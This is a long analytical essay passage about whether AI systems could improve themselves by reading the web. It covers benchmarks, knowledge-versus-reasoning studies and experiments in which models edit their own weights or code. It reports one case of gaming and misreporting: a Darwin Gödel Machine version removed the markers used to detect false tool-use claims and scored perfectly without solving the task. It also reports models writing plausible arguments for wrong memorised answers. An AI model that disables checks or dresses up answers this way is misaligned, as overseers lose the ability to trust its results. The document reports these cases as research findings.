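In September 2026, Epoch AI used a set of 68 open problems, of which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved two in a run with a fixed budget. The implications for web access depend on whether Astra could search during the run, which the score alone doesn't show. If it could, it left 66 problems unsolved within the budget even with access to the mathematical literature. If it couldn't, the result is evidence of what the model could do from its training, and searching might have helped it solve some of the others. In either case, solving two problems that specialists had failed to solve would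 be a real achievement, and a larger budget might produce more solutions.

Current models do much better on recent results that mathematicians have already proved. On 49 problems that the website MathArena took from research papers for its June 2026 test, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8 per cent without tools and 91.3 per cent with them. It attempted each problem four times, so the difference is one attempt in 196. Anthropic doesn't specify which tools the model had, but they probably didn't include unrestricted search, because the model could then have found the answers in the papers' published summaries. The result is therefore better evidence about running code than about reading, and a model already scoring above 90 per cent had little room to improve.

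### How the gain depends on the task and the reader

Web access matters most when the task is to find something, but a model also has to be good at searching. BrowseComp tests only whether a model can find information that is already online. When OpenAI released the test in April 2025, GPT-4o scored 0.6 per cent without browsing and 1.9 per cent with it. Deep Research, which OpenAI had trained to browse, scored 51.5 per cent. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8 per cent.

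When Anthropic raised the amount of text a model could use on a BrowseComp question, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 improved but the older Sonnet 4.5 did not. Opus 4.6 still scored about 20 points higher than Opus 4.5 when both used the same average amount of text. So models get some of the benefit of the web only after developers improve them.

Part of that improvement can come from software around the model. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, built a system that checks each step of a model's reasoning for signs of uncertainty and searches only when it finds them. On three sets of questions that require linking several facts, it scored about 10 points higher on average than the usual method of searching once at the start. On the hardest set, it also beat a method that searched at regular intervals, by 71.2 to 65.4, with about half as many searches. The gain came from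 changing when the model read, without changing its weights, although someone had to design, train and test the system that decides when to search.

Running several copies of a model as a team also helps it find information. A team of ten copies of Opus 5 scored 93.6 per cent on BrowseComp, 3.1 percentage points above the best result for one copy, and finished 5.9 times as fast as a single copy with a large text allowance. Five copies were 5.6 times as fast, so adding five more saved very little time.

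Web access can turn a fixed model's near-certain failure into success when the answer is a published fact and the model searches well. It raises scores moderately on broad exams, especially for models that know less. On problems that require a long argument from unfamiliar ideas, giving the model the right concept can help a great deal, but giving it papers that contain the concept may help little or even do harm. An AI that matched a capable professional would probably get most of these benefits within hours of going online. They would make it better informed on almost every subject, but they give little reason to expect its reasoning to keep improving as it read more.

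## Training experiments that separate knowledge from reasoning

Language models are the best evidence that reading can add more than knowledge. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) describes GPT-3, which OpenAI pretrained mostly on web pages and books. Given some worked examples in its context window, GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have remembered most of the answers.

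GPT-3 also had far more weights than earlier models, so its new abilities might have come from its size. In 2022 DeepMind published a comparison that helps to separate the effect of size from that of training text. Its model Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights as the earlier Gopher but trained on more than four times as much text, with about the same total computing power. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on the MMLU exams, compared with Gopher's 60.0. The extra text improved more than recall, because Chinchilla also scored 65.1 per cent against Gopher's 54.4 on BIG-bench, a varied set of tasks that includes many tests of reasoning. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

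Nobody designs the weights that pretraining produces. A sceptic could still call pretraining redesign because it changes the weights, but then an AI that changed its weights by learning from the internet would also be redesigning itself.

The order of events supports the sceptic more. The models read a great deal while still well below human level at many kinds of work, as Tomasik and other critics of the content overhang had expected. A human-level AI built the same way would therefore already have most of the benefit of that reading.

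### What in the text does the work

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to find which training documents influenced particular answers. They used influence functions, which estimate how much less likely an answer would be if the model had never seen a given document. Measuring this exactly would mean retraining the model without each document in turn, which would take too much computation for millions of documents. For each of two Cohere models, they ranked 5 million documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

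For factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, the 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55 per cent of the questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For mathematical questions they almost never included it, even when the answer was somewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that helped with one question about the slope of a line usually helped with slope questions that used different numbers. Many of these documents showed how to do the calculation, as a formula or in program code.

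The models therefore seem to have learned methods from the text and applied them to new numbers, as a pupil learns algebra from worked examples. This is good evidence that reading can teach reusable methods, but the evidence covers only simple arithmetic, slopes and linear equations. It doesn't show that learning a method for slopes helps with unrelated problems. Code was unusually influential in all the mathematical tasks, so it may teach something more general.

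Later experiments changed the training material directly. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on sequences produced by simple algorithms, such as correctly nested brackets or lists of symbols with the duplicates removed. The sequences contained no facts about the world. In very small models, training on brackets raised accuracy from 10 to 98 per cent on a task that involved looking up one of 30 paired items. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled sequences that had helped, keeping the symbols but destroying the pattern.

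The researchers then tried the method on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. After a warm-up equal to only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the training material, the models needed just 55 per cent as much web text as ordinary models to predict it equally well. They needed 67 per cent as much program code and 86 per cent as much mathematics. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) similarly reports that training first on patterns generated on a grid by small neural networks made later training on text up to 1.6 times as fast.

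These results make it more plausible that a better reader could get more out of familiar text. They also give the sceptic a good example of redesign, because researchers improved the models' ability to learn by changing what the models were trained on first, without giving them more text.

### Training without any human text

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, went further and used no human text for training at all. Researchers at Tel Aviv and Stanford universities worked on the study, which Buș (2026), in *Inteligența artificială își schimbă regulile de învățare*, reported after Tel Aviv University publicised it in November 2026. Two small networks start with random weights. The first, the generator, writes short computer programs, and the second, the learner, tries to predict the output of those programs one symbol at a time. Each round has three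 steps:

1. The generator writes a batch of programs.
2. A simple simulated computer runs them and produces sequences of symbols.
3. The learner adjusts its weights to predict the sequences better, and the generator adjusts its own to write more useful programs.

It is hard to decide which programs are useful. Cowsik and colleagues rewarded the generator for programs that would push the learner's weights in a direction related to its recent progress. An easy sequence would hardly change the weights, and random noise would push them in an unrelated direction, so neither should earn much reward. If the reward were for sequences that were hard to predict, the generator could earn it by producing noise.

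By round 512, the generator had written a program for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The researchers estimated that generating programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds to produce one.

With more computing power for this training, the learner got better at predicting real text, images, speech and music, none of which it had trained on. It could also learn simple rules from examples in its context window, such as how to reverse a string of symbols, with almost 100 per cent accuracy. After about eight examples of addition, it had largely learned to add.

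To explain this, Cowsik and colleagues divide what a model can learn from data into two parts. Contingent information is specific to one world or collection of text, such as the date of a battle. Universal structure appears in many kinds of data, such as repetition or one pattern nested inside another. They propose that a model's prediction error, or loss, follows roughly this formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

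Here N is the number of weights, D_c is the amount of contingent information in the training material, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. The other letters are constants. Ordinary text increases both D_c and D_u, but generated sequences can increase only D_u, so they shrink the last term and leave the third unchanged. The missing facts, such as who won a particular battle, therefore limit how low the loss can go, however long the training lasts.

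The formula is a proposed explanation that the study didn't test directly. The experiments used models with fewer than 25 million weights, hundreds of times smaller than an ordinary small language model. The researchers used some real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, but not to adjust the weights. For text and code, practice on artificial grammars designed to resemble language worked better than practice on the self-made programs.

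Even so, the study suggests that some general ability can come from practice on material with no information about the world, rather than from reading. A faster computer could provide more of that practice without an internet connection, but the AI would still need a source of facts.

### Good reasoning with poor recall

Much larger models can also be good at reasoning and poor at recalling facts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights. OpenAI tested them on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. The models had no web access on SimpleQA, and the model card does not state the reasoning setting used for it. On the other tests, they were set to reason at length. The table gives the percentage of correct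 answers.

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, no tools | 91.7 | 92.5 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 98.7 | 97.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science), no tools | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 85.3 | 90.0 |
| SimpleQA | 6.7 | 16.8 |

The larger model has more than five times as many weights as the smaller one and answered two and a half times as many factual questions correctly, but it scored less than one point higher in the competition without tools. The smaller model gave wrong answers to 91.4 per cent of the SimpleQA questions, so it rarely declined to answer.

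The smaller model still knows a lot, as its MMLU score shows. SimpleQA's questions were chosen because GPT-4 often got them wrong, so many are obscure. OpenAI also trained both models on trillions of tokens with an emphasis on science, mathematics and programming, which would have covered the standard methods for competition problems. The comparison shows that a model can be excellent at mathematics without a large store of miscellaneous facts, but not that it could do so without knowing those methods.

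OpenAI also tested each model at three levels of reasoning effort, which change how much the model writes before it answers but not its weights. Extra reasoning helped the smaller model far more on AIME 2025, where it could work out the answers, than on MMLU, where it mostly had to know them. Its AIME score without tools rose from 37.1 per cent at the low level to 72.1 at the medium level and 91.7 at the high level, while its MMLU score rose only from 80.4 to 85.3 between the low and high levels.

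OpenAI doesn't say how much of the high score came from reasoning training. DeepSeek gave a clearer comparison in its January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1. The company gave a pretrained model extensive practice on problems and rewarded it when an automatic check found its answers correct. It didn't fine-tune the model on worked solutions first or give it new reference material. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

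It is less clear that such training creates new abilities. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reasoning training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved at least as many when given enough attempts. Reasoning training may therefore mostly help a model find solutions it could already reach after pretraining. If so, more of its ability comes from reading, although newer training methods may go further than the ones in that study.

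### Recall and reasoning in the same network

Researchers have also studied whether recall and reasoning use different parts of a model. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for parts of the weights that mattered for only a few texts. They measured how sensitive a model's predictions were to small changes in each part, averaged over about 20 million tokens. A part that helps with many texts scores high on this measure, while one that stores a single passage scores low. They then removed the low-scoring parts from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model with openly available training data.

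The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept on several tests of each kind.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Factual questions with a source supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16 |

Removing most of the model's ability to recite text did almost no harm to its logical reasoning, and some scores improved. The sceptic's argument depends on this kind of separation. But performance in mathematics fell more than factual recall did. In one problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the original model had memorised sums or used specialised machinery to calculate them.

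The OLMo result is compatible with gpt-oss doing well at mathematics despite its poor recall, because the two results concern different kinds of knowledge. The gpt-oss models lack many obscure facts about the world, while the edit to OLMo damaged its ability to calculate, which any mathematical argument with numbers in it needs. "Reasoning" therefore covers several skills, and some of them depend on narrow parts of the network in much the same way as facts do.

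A model may also use both recall and reasoning to reach an answer. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) interfered with each separately. They disturbed the reasoning by inserting a false hint, such as a claim that an expert preferred another answer, and disturbed the memory by training the model to associate the question with a wrong answer. Either change could make a model abandon an answer it had previously got right. The effect was stronger when both changes pointed to the same wrong answer. When they pointed to different wrong answers, the model sometimes followed the hint and sometimes the false memory.

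Some models produced the false answer from memory and then wrote a plausible argument for it, which made it look as if they had reasoned their way to the answer. This was more common in models that learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's solutions than in models that practised with rewards.

Larger models and those trained with rewards resisted both kinds of interference better. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that these models rely more on reasoning. They may also just be harder to mislead, since a model that relied heavily on its own reasoning might be more affected by a false hint placed in that reasoning. But the researchers also found that making a model forget memorised answers during reasoning training could improve its accuracy, including on other kinds of problems. A model is less likely to learn the method when it can get its reward by remembering the answer.

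Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, compared models without altering them. Across 24 tests, they found that the models' internal activity differed systematically between tasks that depend mainly on recall and tasks that depend mainly on reasoning. They treat recall and reasoning as two ends of a range, because most tasks need both, and they don't claim that the patterns they measured cause the answers. Overall, the evidence supports a partial separation between knowledge and reasoning. Developers can improve reasoning without adding many facts, but they can't assume that the two occupy separate parts of the model.

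### Puzzles that need little knowledge

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to depend as little as possible on stored knowledge. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Training on more text raised scores surprisingly little at first. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that GPT-3 had scored zero on the first version and that GPT-4o, a much more capable model trained on more text, scored only about 5 per cent in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which had reasoning training, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent when given 172 times as much computing.

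The second version, ARC-AGI-2, was much harder for the models of the time. o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software.

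On these tests, models went from almost complete failure to a high score in little more than a year, and in one case in six months. Reasoning training and longer computation probably explain a large part of this improvement. Knowing more about the world can't explain much of it, because facts about history or chemistry don't help with coloured grids. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 is the best evidence that reasoning training and longer computation helped. However, OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on most of the public practice puzzles, so some of its success came from preparing for the test.

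Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each change contributed to the later gains. Between o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could have changed the model's size, its pretraining text, its reasoning training and the computing used for each answer, and it hasn't published enough to separate their effects. Developers can also generate huge numbers of similar puzzles for models to practise on. In December 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number codes for colours in its reasoning, although the instructions hadn't mentioned them, which suggests that it had seen a lot of ARC material in training. Under Chollet's definition, a model would get less credit for a skill it acquired through so much practice.

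The software around a model also affects its score. On the day Astra scored 62.7 per cent, it scored 99.9 per cent with other software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the context window. The weights didn't change, so better handling of the model's own past moves raised the score by 37 points.

All of these models were pretrained on text before they learned to reason at length. The results show that pretraining alone was not enough with the methods of 2024, but not whether reasoning training would have worked as well on a model pretrained on much less text.

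### Teaching a finished model new documents

Reading the internet would permanently improve a language model only if the model were trained further on what it read. This is hard because one pass through a text changes the weights only slightly, and the model can usually recall little of the text afterward.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used invented biographies to measure how much knowledge a model can store. When a model saw each fact about 1,000 times during training, it could store roughly 2 bits of knowledge per weight. With 100 exposures, it stored about half as much. These figures describe how efficiently a model fills its memory, not the minimum number of exposures needed to learn a single fact. A large model can remember a striking sentence after far fewer. In ordinary pretraining, thousands of pages mention a famous fact, while an obscure fact may appear on only one.

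A model also needs to be trained on a fact in different forms, not just on exact repetitions of it. Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that went from B to A. If it learned only that a certain woman composed a certain symphony, it might name the symphony when asked about her but fail to name her when asked about the symphony.

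In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang and colleagues (2024) used one AI model to turn 265 books and articles, about 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of text discussing how the people and ideas in them were connected. They then tested a second model, Llama 3 8B, on questions about the books and articles without letting it look at them. It answered about 39 per cent correctly before any further training, 38 per cent after training on the original texts, and 56 per cent after training on the generated text. When the model could search the original texts instead of training on them, it scored about 60 per cent.

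That is 350 tokens of training text for every original token. To learn an unfamiliar encyclopedia the size of Wikipedia this way, an AI would need about 2.3 trillion tokens of rewritten text. If 1,000 copies of the AI each wrote 100 tokens a second, they would take about nine months to produce it, whereas they could read the encyclopedia once in 11 minutes. Better methods could shorten this a great deal, and more copies would share the work, but lasting learning currently takes far more work than reading.

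*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that trains a model to write its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes notes about its content and implications. Ordinary training on these notes then adjusts the model's weights, and the researchers test it on questions about the passage without showing it the text. Notes that lead to better answers earn a reward, so the model learns to write notes that teach it more.

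A model with 7 billion weights had an accuracy of 32.7 per cent before it saw the passage and 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. Adding the model's own notes raised accuracy to 39.7 per cent before the reward training and 47.0 per cent after two rounds of it. Notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger and far more capable model, gave 46.3 per cent, so the smaller model had learned to write notes that helped it slightly more. However, testing each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, and the method needed questions with known answers to decide which notes to reward. An AI reading unfamiliar research would often have no such answers.

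SEAL also didn't prevent forgetting. The model's accuracy on earlier passages fell as it learned new ones. This problem is common because the same weights store many facts and skills, so changing them to fit new text can damage what the model learned before. Developers usually limit the damage by mixing earlier material into the new training, which takes more computation.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on new facts in the ordinary way, and its score on an older set of general questions fell by 89 per cent. When they trained only a small set of added weights, it fell by 71 per cent. Their own method gave the model a large internal memory and updated only the entries that the new facts used unusually often. The model learned as many new facts this way, and its score fell by only 11 per cent. In this experiment, the ability to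 keep learning from reading depended on redesigning the model.

Continual learning, the ability to keep learning without losing earlier skills, is still mostly a research problem. Developers rely instead on searches, saved notes and occasional retraining. People learn on the job for years without forgetting how to do arithmetic, so an AI that fully matched a capable professional would presumably already need some solution to this problem. It might then learn from reading much more efficiently than current models can.

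Even that wouldn't show that its reasoning would keep improving. The main tests of SEAL and of Yang's method measured whether a model could answer questions about the documents it had studied. To support the forecast that reading would carry an AI far beyond human level, an experiment would need to show that an already highly capable model becomes much better at problems the text doesn't cover after studying a large body of new text.

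## What redesigning an AI system takes

The sceptic's third step is that a real gain in ability needs redesign, which is slow because somebody has to test and debug the new version. How slow depends on how long each round of changes and tests takes, and on how many rounds fail before one succeeds. An AI can check a faster sorting program in a second, but a company that has designed a new chip waits months for a factory to make one to test.

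### One round of changes and tests

Suppose that a model does badly on long mathematical problems and its developers want to fix it. One round of the work might go like this:

1. A researcher suspects that the model loses track of its early steps, and proposes a change to how it stores them.
2. Engineers write the new code and train a model with it, usually a small one to save money.
3. The old and new models answer the same problems, none of which the team used while designing the change.
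4. If the new model does worse, or does better at algebra but worse at geometry, the team looks for the fault. It may be in the idea, the code or the test.
5. The team keeps the change, discards it, or repairs it and starts another round.

A faster thinker would save the most time on proposing changes and finding faults. Thinking faster would not speed up training and testing, which run at the speed of the chips.

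The test needs fresh problems because a team that tries many changes will sometimes find a useless one that scores well by chance. If the team tests 20 useless changes and accepts any result that chance would produce only one time in 20, it will accept at least one of them about 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Retesting the accepted changes on new problems exposes most of these flukes.

Small improvements also take a great deal of testing to detect. If two versions of a model each answer n different problems, and each gets a share p of them right, the difference between their scores has a typical random error of:

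standard error = √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If two versions of a model each answer 500 problems and get about 57 per cent right, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 3.1 percentage points, so a real improvement of one point would be hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing the error to half a point would take about 20,000 problems per version. Fewer problems are needed if both versions answer the same ones, because hard problems then lower both scores.

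### Whether a program can debug itself

James Bach, a professional software tester, thinks that debugging rules out runaway self-improvement. In *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It* (2007), he argued that a program capable of taking over from humanity would need an even better program to debug it, which would need a still better one, and so on without end. He predicted that the resources needed to get past this "Complexity Barrier" would approach infinity.

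Contrary to the argument's assumption, a debugger often doesn't have to be more capable than what it debugs, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can still check a finished one in a minute or two. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Similarly, a program can time two versions of its own code and keep the faster one without understanding why it is faster.

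Bach makes a stronger point when he asks how anyone would test for intelligence. A sudoku has exact rules, but nobody can write down the correct output for good scientific judgement. In reply to a reader, he also hoped for a gradual singularity, in which many small reliability problems would slow progress and give people time to adjust. This milder forecast assumes only that tests take time and sometimes miss things, so it doesn't depend on the endless series of debuggers.

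When Bach wrote, the history of self-improving programs supported his view. Hall (2007) reported in *Self-improving AI* that many researchers called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy", because every program built to improve itself had stalled at a disappointingly low level. Lenat's Eurisko was one of the more successful attempts. A theoretical explanation was that a learner needs built-in assumptions to learn quickly, but the stronger they are, the fewer kinds of things it can learn.

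Hall still thought that unlimited improvement was possible. Evolution also searches blindly and builds on what it finds, yet it did not stall at single-celled life. The example of science persuaded him most. Individual scientists have limited memories and lifespans, but the scientific community keeps replacing its own theories and has no obvious upper limit. Hall argued that if people can build a machine that matches a person, they can build one that does what the whole community does.

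That would answer the claim that self-improvement must stall, but it would leave its speed largely uncertain. The scientific community corrects itself through experiments and arguments that can take decades, and a machine version would still have to do the experiments.

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. In science, for example, the number of researchers and their tools have grown enormously, but he thought progress had stayed roughly steady, partly because researchers now have more to learn and more colleagues to keep up with. He also argued that a mind's intelligence depends on its body, surroundings and culture, so improving the brain alone would not be enough.

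In a reply published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), where he works, Yudkowsky denied that he or Bostrom had ever imagined a mind solving problems independently of its environment. He also gave an example of an AI that no longer needed its culture. People learn the board game Go from teachers and centuries of recorded games, and even a very talented person who had to invent all the strategy alone would lose to a professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from records of human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero learned without them and was far better than any person after three days of playing against itself.

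AlphaGo Zero shows that a redesign can remove an apparent bottleneck. But it was unusually easy to test, because the rules of Go determine who has won and the program played about 4.9 million games in those three days. A new drug or a chip factory can't be tested that quickly, since the bottlenecks Chollet describes there are physical.

### A model that edited its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a November 2026 preprint by Fan, He and colleagues, tested Bach's claim quite directly by asking a language model to find and correct a fault in itself. The model, Alibaba's freely available Qwen3.5 27B, has 27 billion weights. It could read and overwrite these weights as data, but it had no web access, and the software blocked every ordinary method of training. By contrast, SEAL, the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, changes the weights by ordinary training.

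At the start of each session, the model received its graded answers to 256 practice problems in mathematics. It could then write code to examine or change its weights, look at the numbers inside its network as it processed a text, or run itself on practice problems with and without its latest edit. It could run itself up to 20 times and execute code up to 200 times. The changes affected only these test runs, and the model that planned them kept its original weights.

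In one debugging session, the original model often ran out of its token allowance before finishing an answer, but 96 per cent of its finished answers were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it had trouble stopping. It compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers, and found the biggest difference in the later layers of the network. When it weakened that difference at layer 56 of 64, and then at layer 48, most of its test results got worse. It then guessed that the problem began earlier, and made a much smaller change at layer 8. Results were better with this edit in three tests in a row, so the model submitted it.

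The edit raised the system's accuracy from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent on 490 problems it had never seen, with eight answers to each. The improvement was very small, though chance is unlikely to explain it.

Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. Before submitting an edit, the model had to test it on a reserved set of practice problems that it couldn't otherwise use. They reported that in the first eight sessions under these rules, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. In three of the five withdrawals, everything it tried had failed its own tests, and in the other two, its changes had almost no benefit on the reserved problems. One of the three submitted edits gained only 0.5 points on the unseen problems, which could easily be chance. The other two did better, as the table shows. The last column is calculated from the two before it, counting every unfinished answer as wrong.

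| Version | Correct answers (%) | Answers that ran out of tokens (%) | Correct among finished answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.2 | 33.6 | 86 |
| Edit from session 2 | 61.3 | 28.8 | 86 |
| Edit from session 8 | 63.8 | 26.1 | 86 |

The model finished more of its answers after the edits, but its finished answers were no more likely to be correct. The edits therefore seem to have helped the model use the ability it already had. Only about 6 per cent of the original model's answers ended in endless repetition, so many of its other unfinished answers might have succeeded with a higher token limit. An edit is still useful because it saves the extra computation on every later answer.

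The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in all 48 of the model's layers that keep a running summary of the text so far. According to the model, this made older material fade from the summary faster, so its long reasoning got stuck less often.

According to the preprint, the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions. But each session began from the original weights, so the improvements did not build on one another. Accuracy rose because each submitted edit replaced the last and the later ones happened to be better. If session 8 had come before session 2, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent.

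Faster tests seem to have helped a lot. In an earlier session with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, the model had time for only seven of its 20 runs, and it withdrew its edit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it used all 20 and found the edit at layer 8. This comparison rests on one session of each kind, but it is consistent with the number of tests limiting what a designer can find.

Fan and colleagues also had the model repair a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of numbers in one part of layer 30 with strong random noise, which reduced the copy's score from 58.5 per cent to zero. They told the undamaged model only that some values were wrong. It found the damaged part and reduced its extreme values, but it also changed 19 undamaged parts. The copy's score recovered to 33 per cent. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged part, the score was 55 per cent,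 so the other changes had made the repair worse.

The repair also worked outside mathematics. On six tests with images that the model had not used when making the repair, the damaged copy's score rose from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the undamaged model.

Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The one with 2 billion weights never made an edit, and about 90 per cent of its code failed to run. The 4-billion model changed 240 parts of itself. The edited version got nothing right in any of its tests, but the model withdrew the changes only at the end. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability appears as models get larger. That may be true, but they report only one complete session of each smaller model editing its own weights, compared with ten for the largest.

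This is good evidence, against Bach, that a program can debug itself without help from a better program. But people chose the task, wrote the testing software, supplied problems with known answers and told the model to reduce its unfinished answers. They also gave it a ready-made function for weakening a chosen direction in its weights. The Rio Times article *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication by 26 November. It also completes a 1947 remark by Alan Turing that the preprint quotes only in part. Turing said that letting a machine alter its own instructions provides a mechanism for learning from experience, but added that "this of course does not get us very far".

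### A stronger model as the editor

Earlier that month, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had described a similar experiment in a blog post. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model with about 800 million weights. The technology site IT之家 reports in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* that 85 of the small model's first 96 test answers hit a limit of 32,768 tokens because the model kept repeating itself.

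Astra could test the small model up to 50 times. It traced the repetition to two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, and the share of its answers that hit the limit fell from 93 to 33.1 per cent. Its score for following instructions rose from 21.0 to 62.3 per cent. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours.

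The researchers then tried the same method on Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in loops. Its mathematics score rose from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent. The Russian report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explains that the model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove.

Both experiments show that a machine can diagnose and fix some faults within a day, much faster than a sceptic might expect, but neither gives a good reason to think that the same method would produce a more intelligent model. A fault such as endless repetition hides ability that the model already has, so fixing it brings a one-time gain. Better reasoning may require changing a very large number of weights, which is what training does.

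### Programs that improve other programs

Most redesign of AI systems happens in ordinary program code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the theoretical ideal, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved the change useful. Such proofs are almost never available for real software. In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues replaced proof with testing in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

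The system began with a simple coding agent, a language model plus software that lets it read and edit files and run programs. In each round, the system picked an agent from its collection and showed a model a record of that agent's failures. The agent then changed its own software, and the new version attempted a set of programming tasks. If the new version still worked, it joined the collection, even if it scored worse than its parent. Some low-scoring versions later led to better ones.

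After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On another coding test, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, but the agent had, for example, given itself better editing tools and started producing several solutions and choosing between them. These changes also helped when the researchers swapped in other language models.

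A run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours a round. Quick automatic tests are safe only if they measure what the designer wants, and these did not always do so. When the researchers asked the system to stop an agent from falsely claiming that it had used a tool, one version removed the markers used to detect such claims. It got a perfect score without solving the problem, and people had to read its code to discover this.

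Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, works on many kinds of program. Language models propose changes to code, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best become the starting point for more changes. According to the company, it found a better way to assign jobs to computers, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969.

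AlphaEvolve also sped up an important calculation in the training of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 23 per cent. Google says this took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of engineers' work. Gemini's total training time fell by only 1 per cent, which suggests that the calculation had taken up about a twentieth of that time.

Anthropic reports much larger gains on an internal task in which Claude has to speed up code that trains a small language model. The company says its models made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

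This task starts from code with a lot of room for improvement, while engineers have already spent years improving the programs that train leading models. A 52-fold gain on the task therefore doesn't mean Claude could make Anthropic's real training 52 times faster. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving is probably a better guide to how much such programs can still be improved, although many small savings can add up.

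All of these programs had a test that a computer could run in minutes or hours. A new training method can take far longer to test, because the full-size model may need weeks or months of training before anybody knows how good it is. Researchers try new methods on small models first and estimate how they will do at full size, but sometimes the benefit shrinks or disappears as the model grows. For example, nobody can tell from Jiang and colleagues' small models whether training on brackets and lists would help a model hundreds of times larger. An AI might predict this better than people can, but it would need large training runs to check its predictions.

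### Designing a chip

In 2007 Hall expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run 1,000 times faster on hardware of the same price. It could then read an average book with full understanding in one second. This assumes that the chip industry doubles the speed it offers for the money every year, which is faster than it has managed since. It also depends on a long series of redesigns, each of which has several stages:

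1. Architects decide what the chip must do and divide it into parts.
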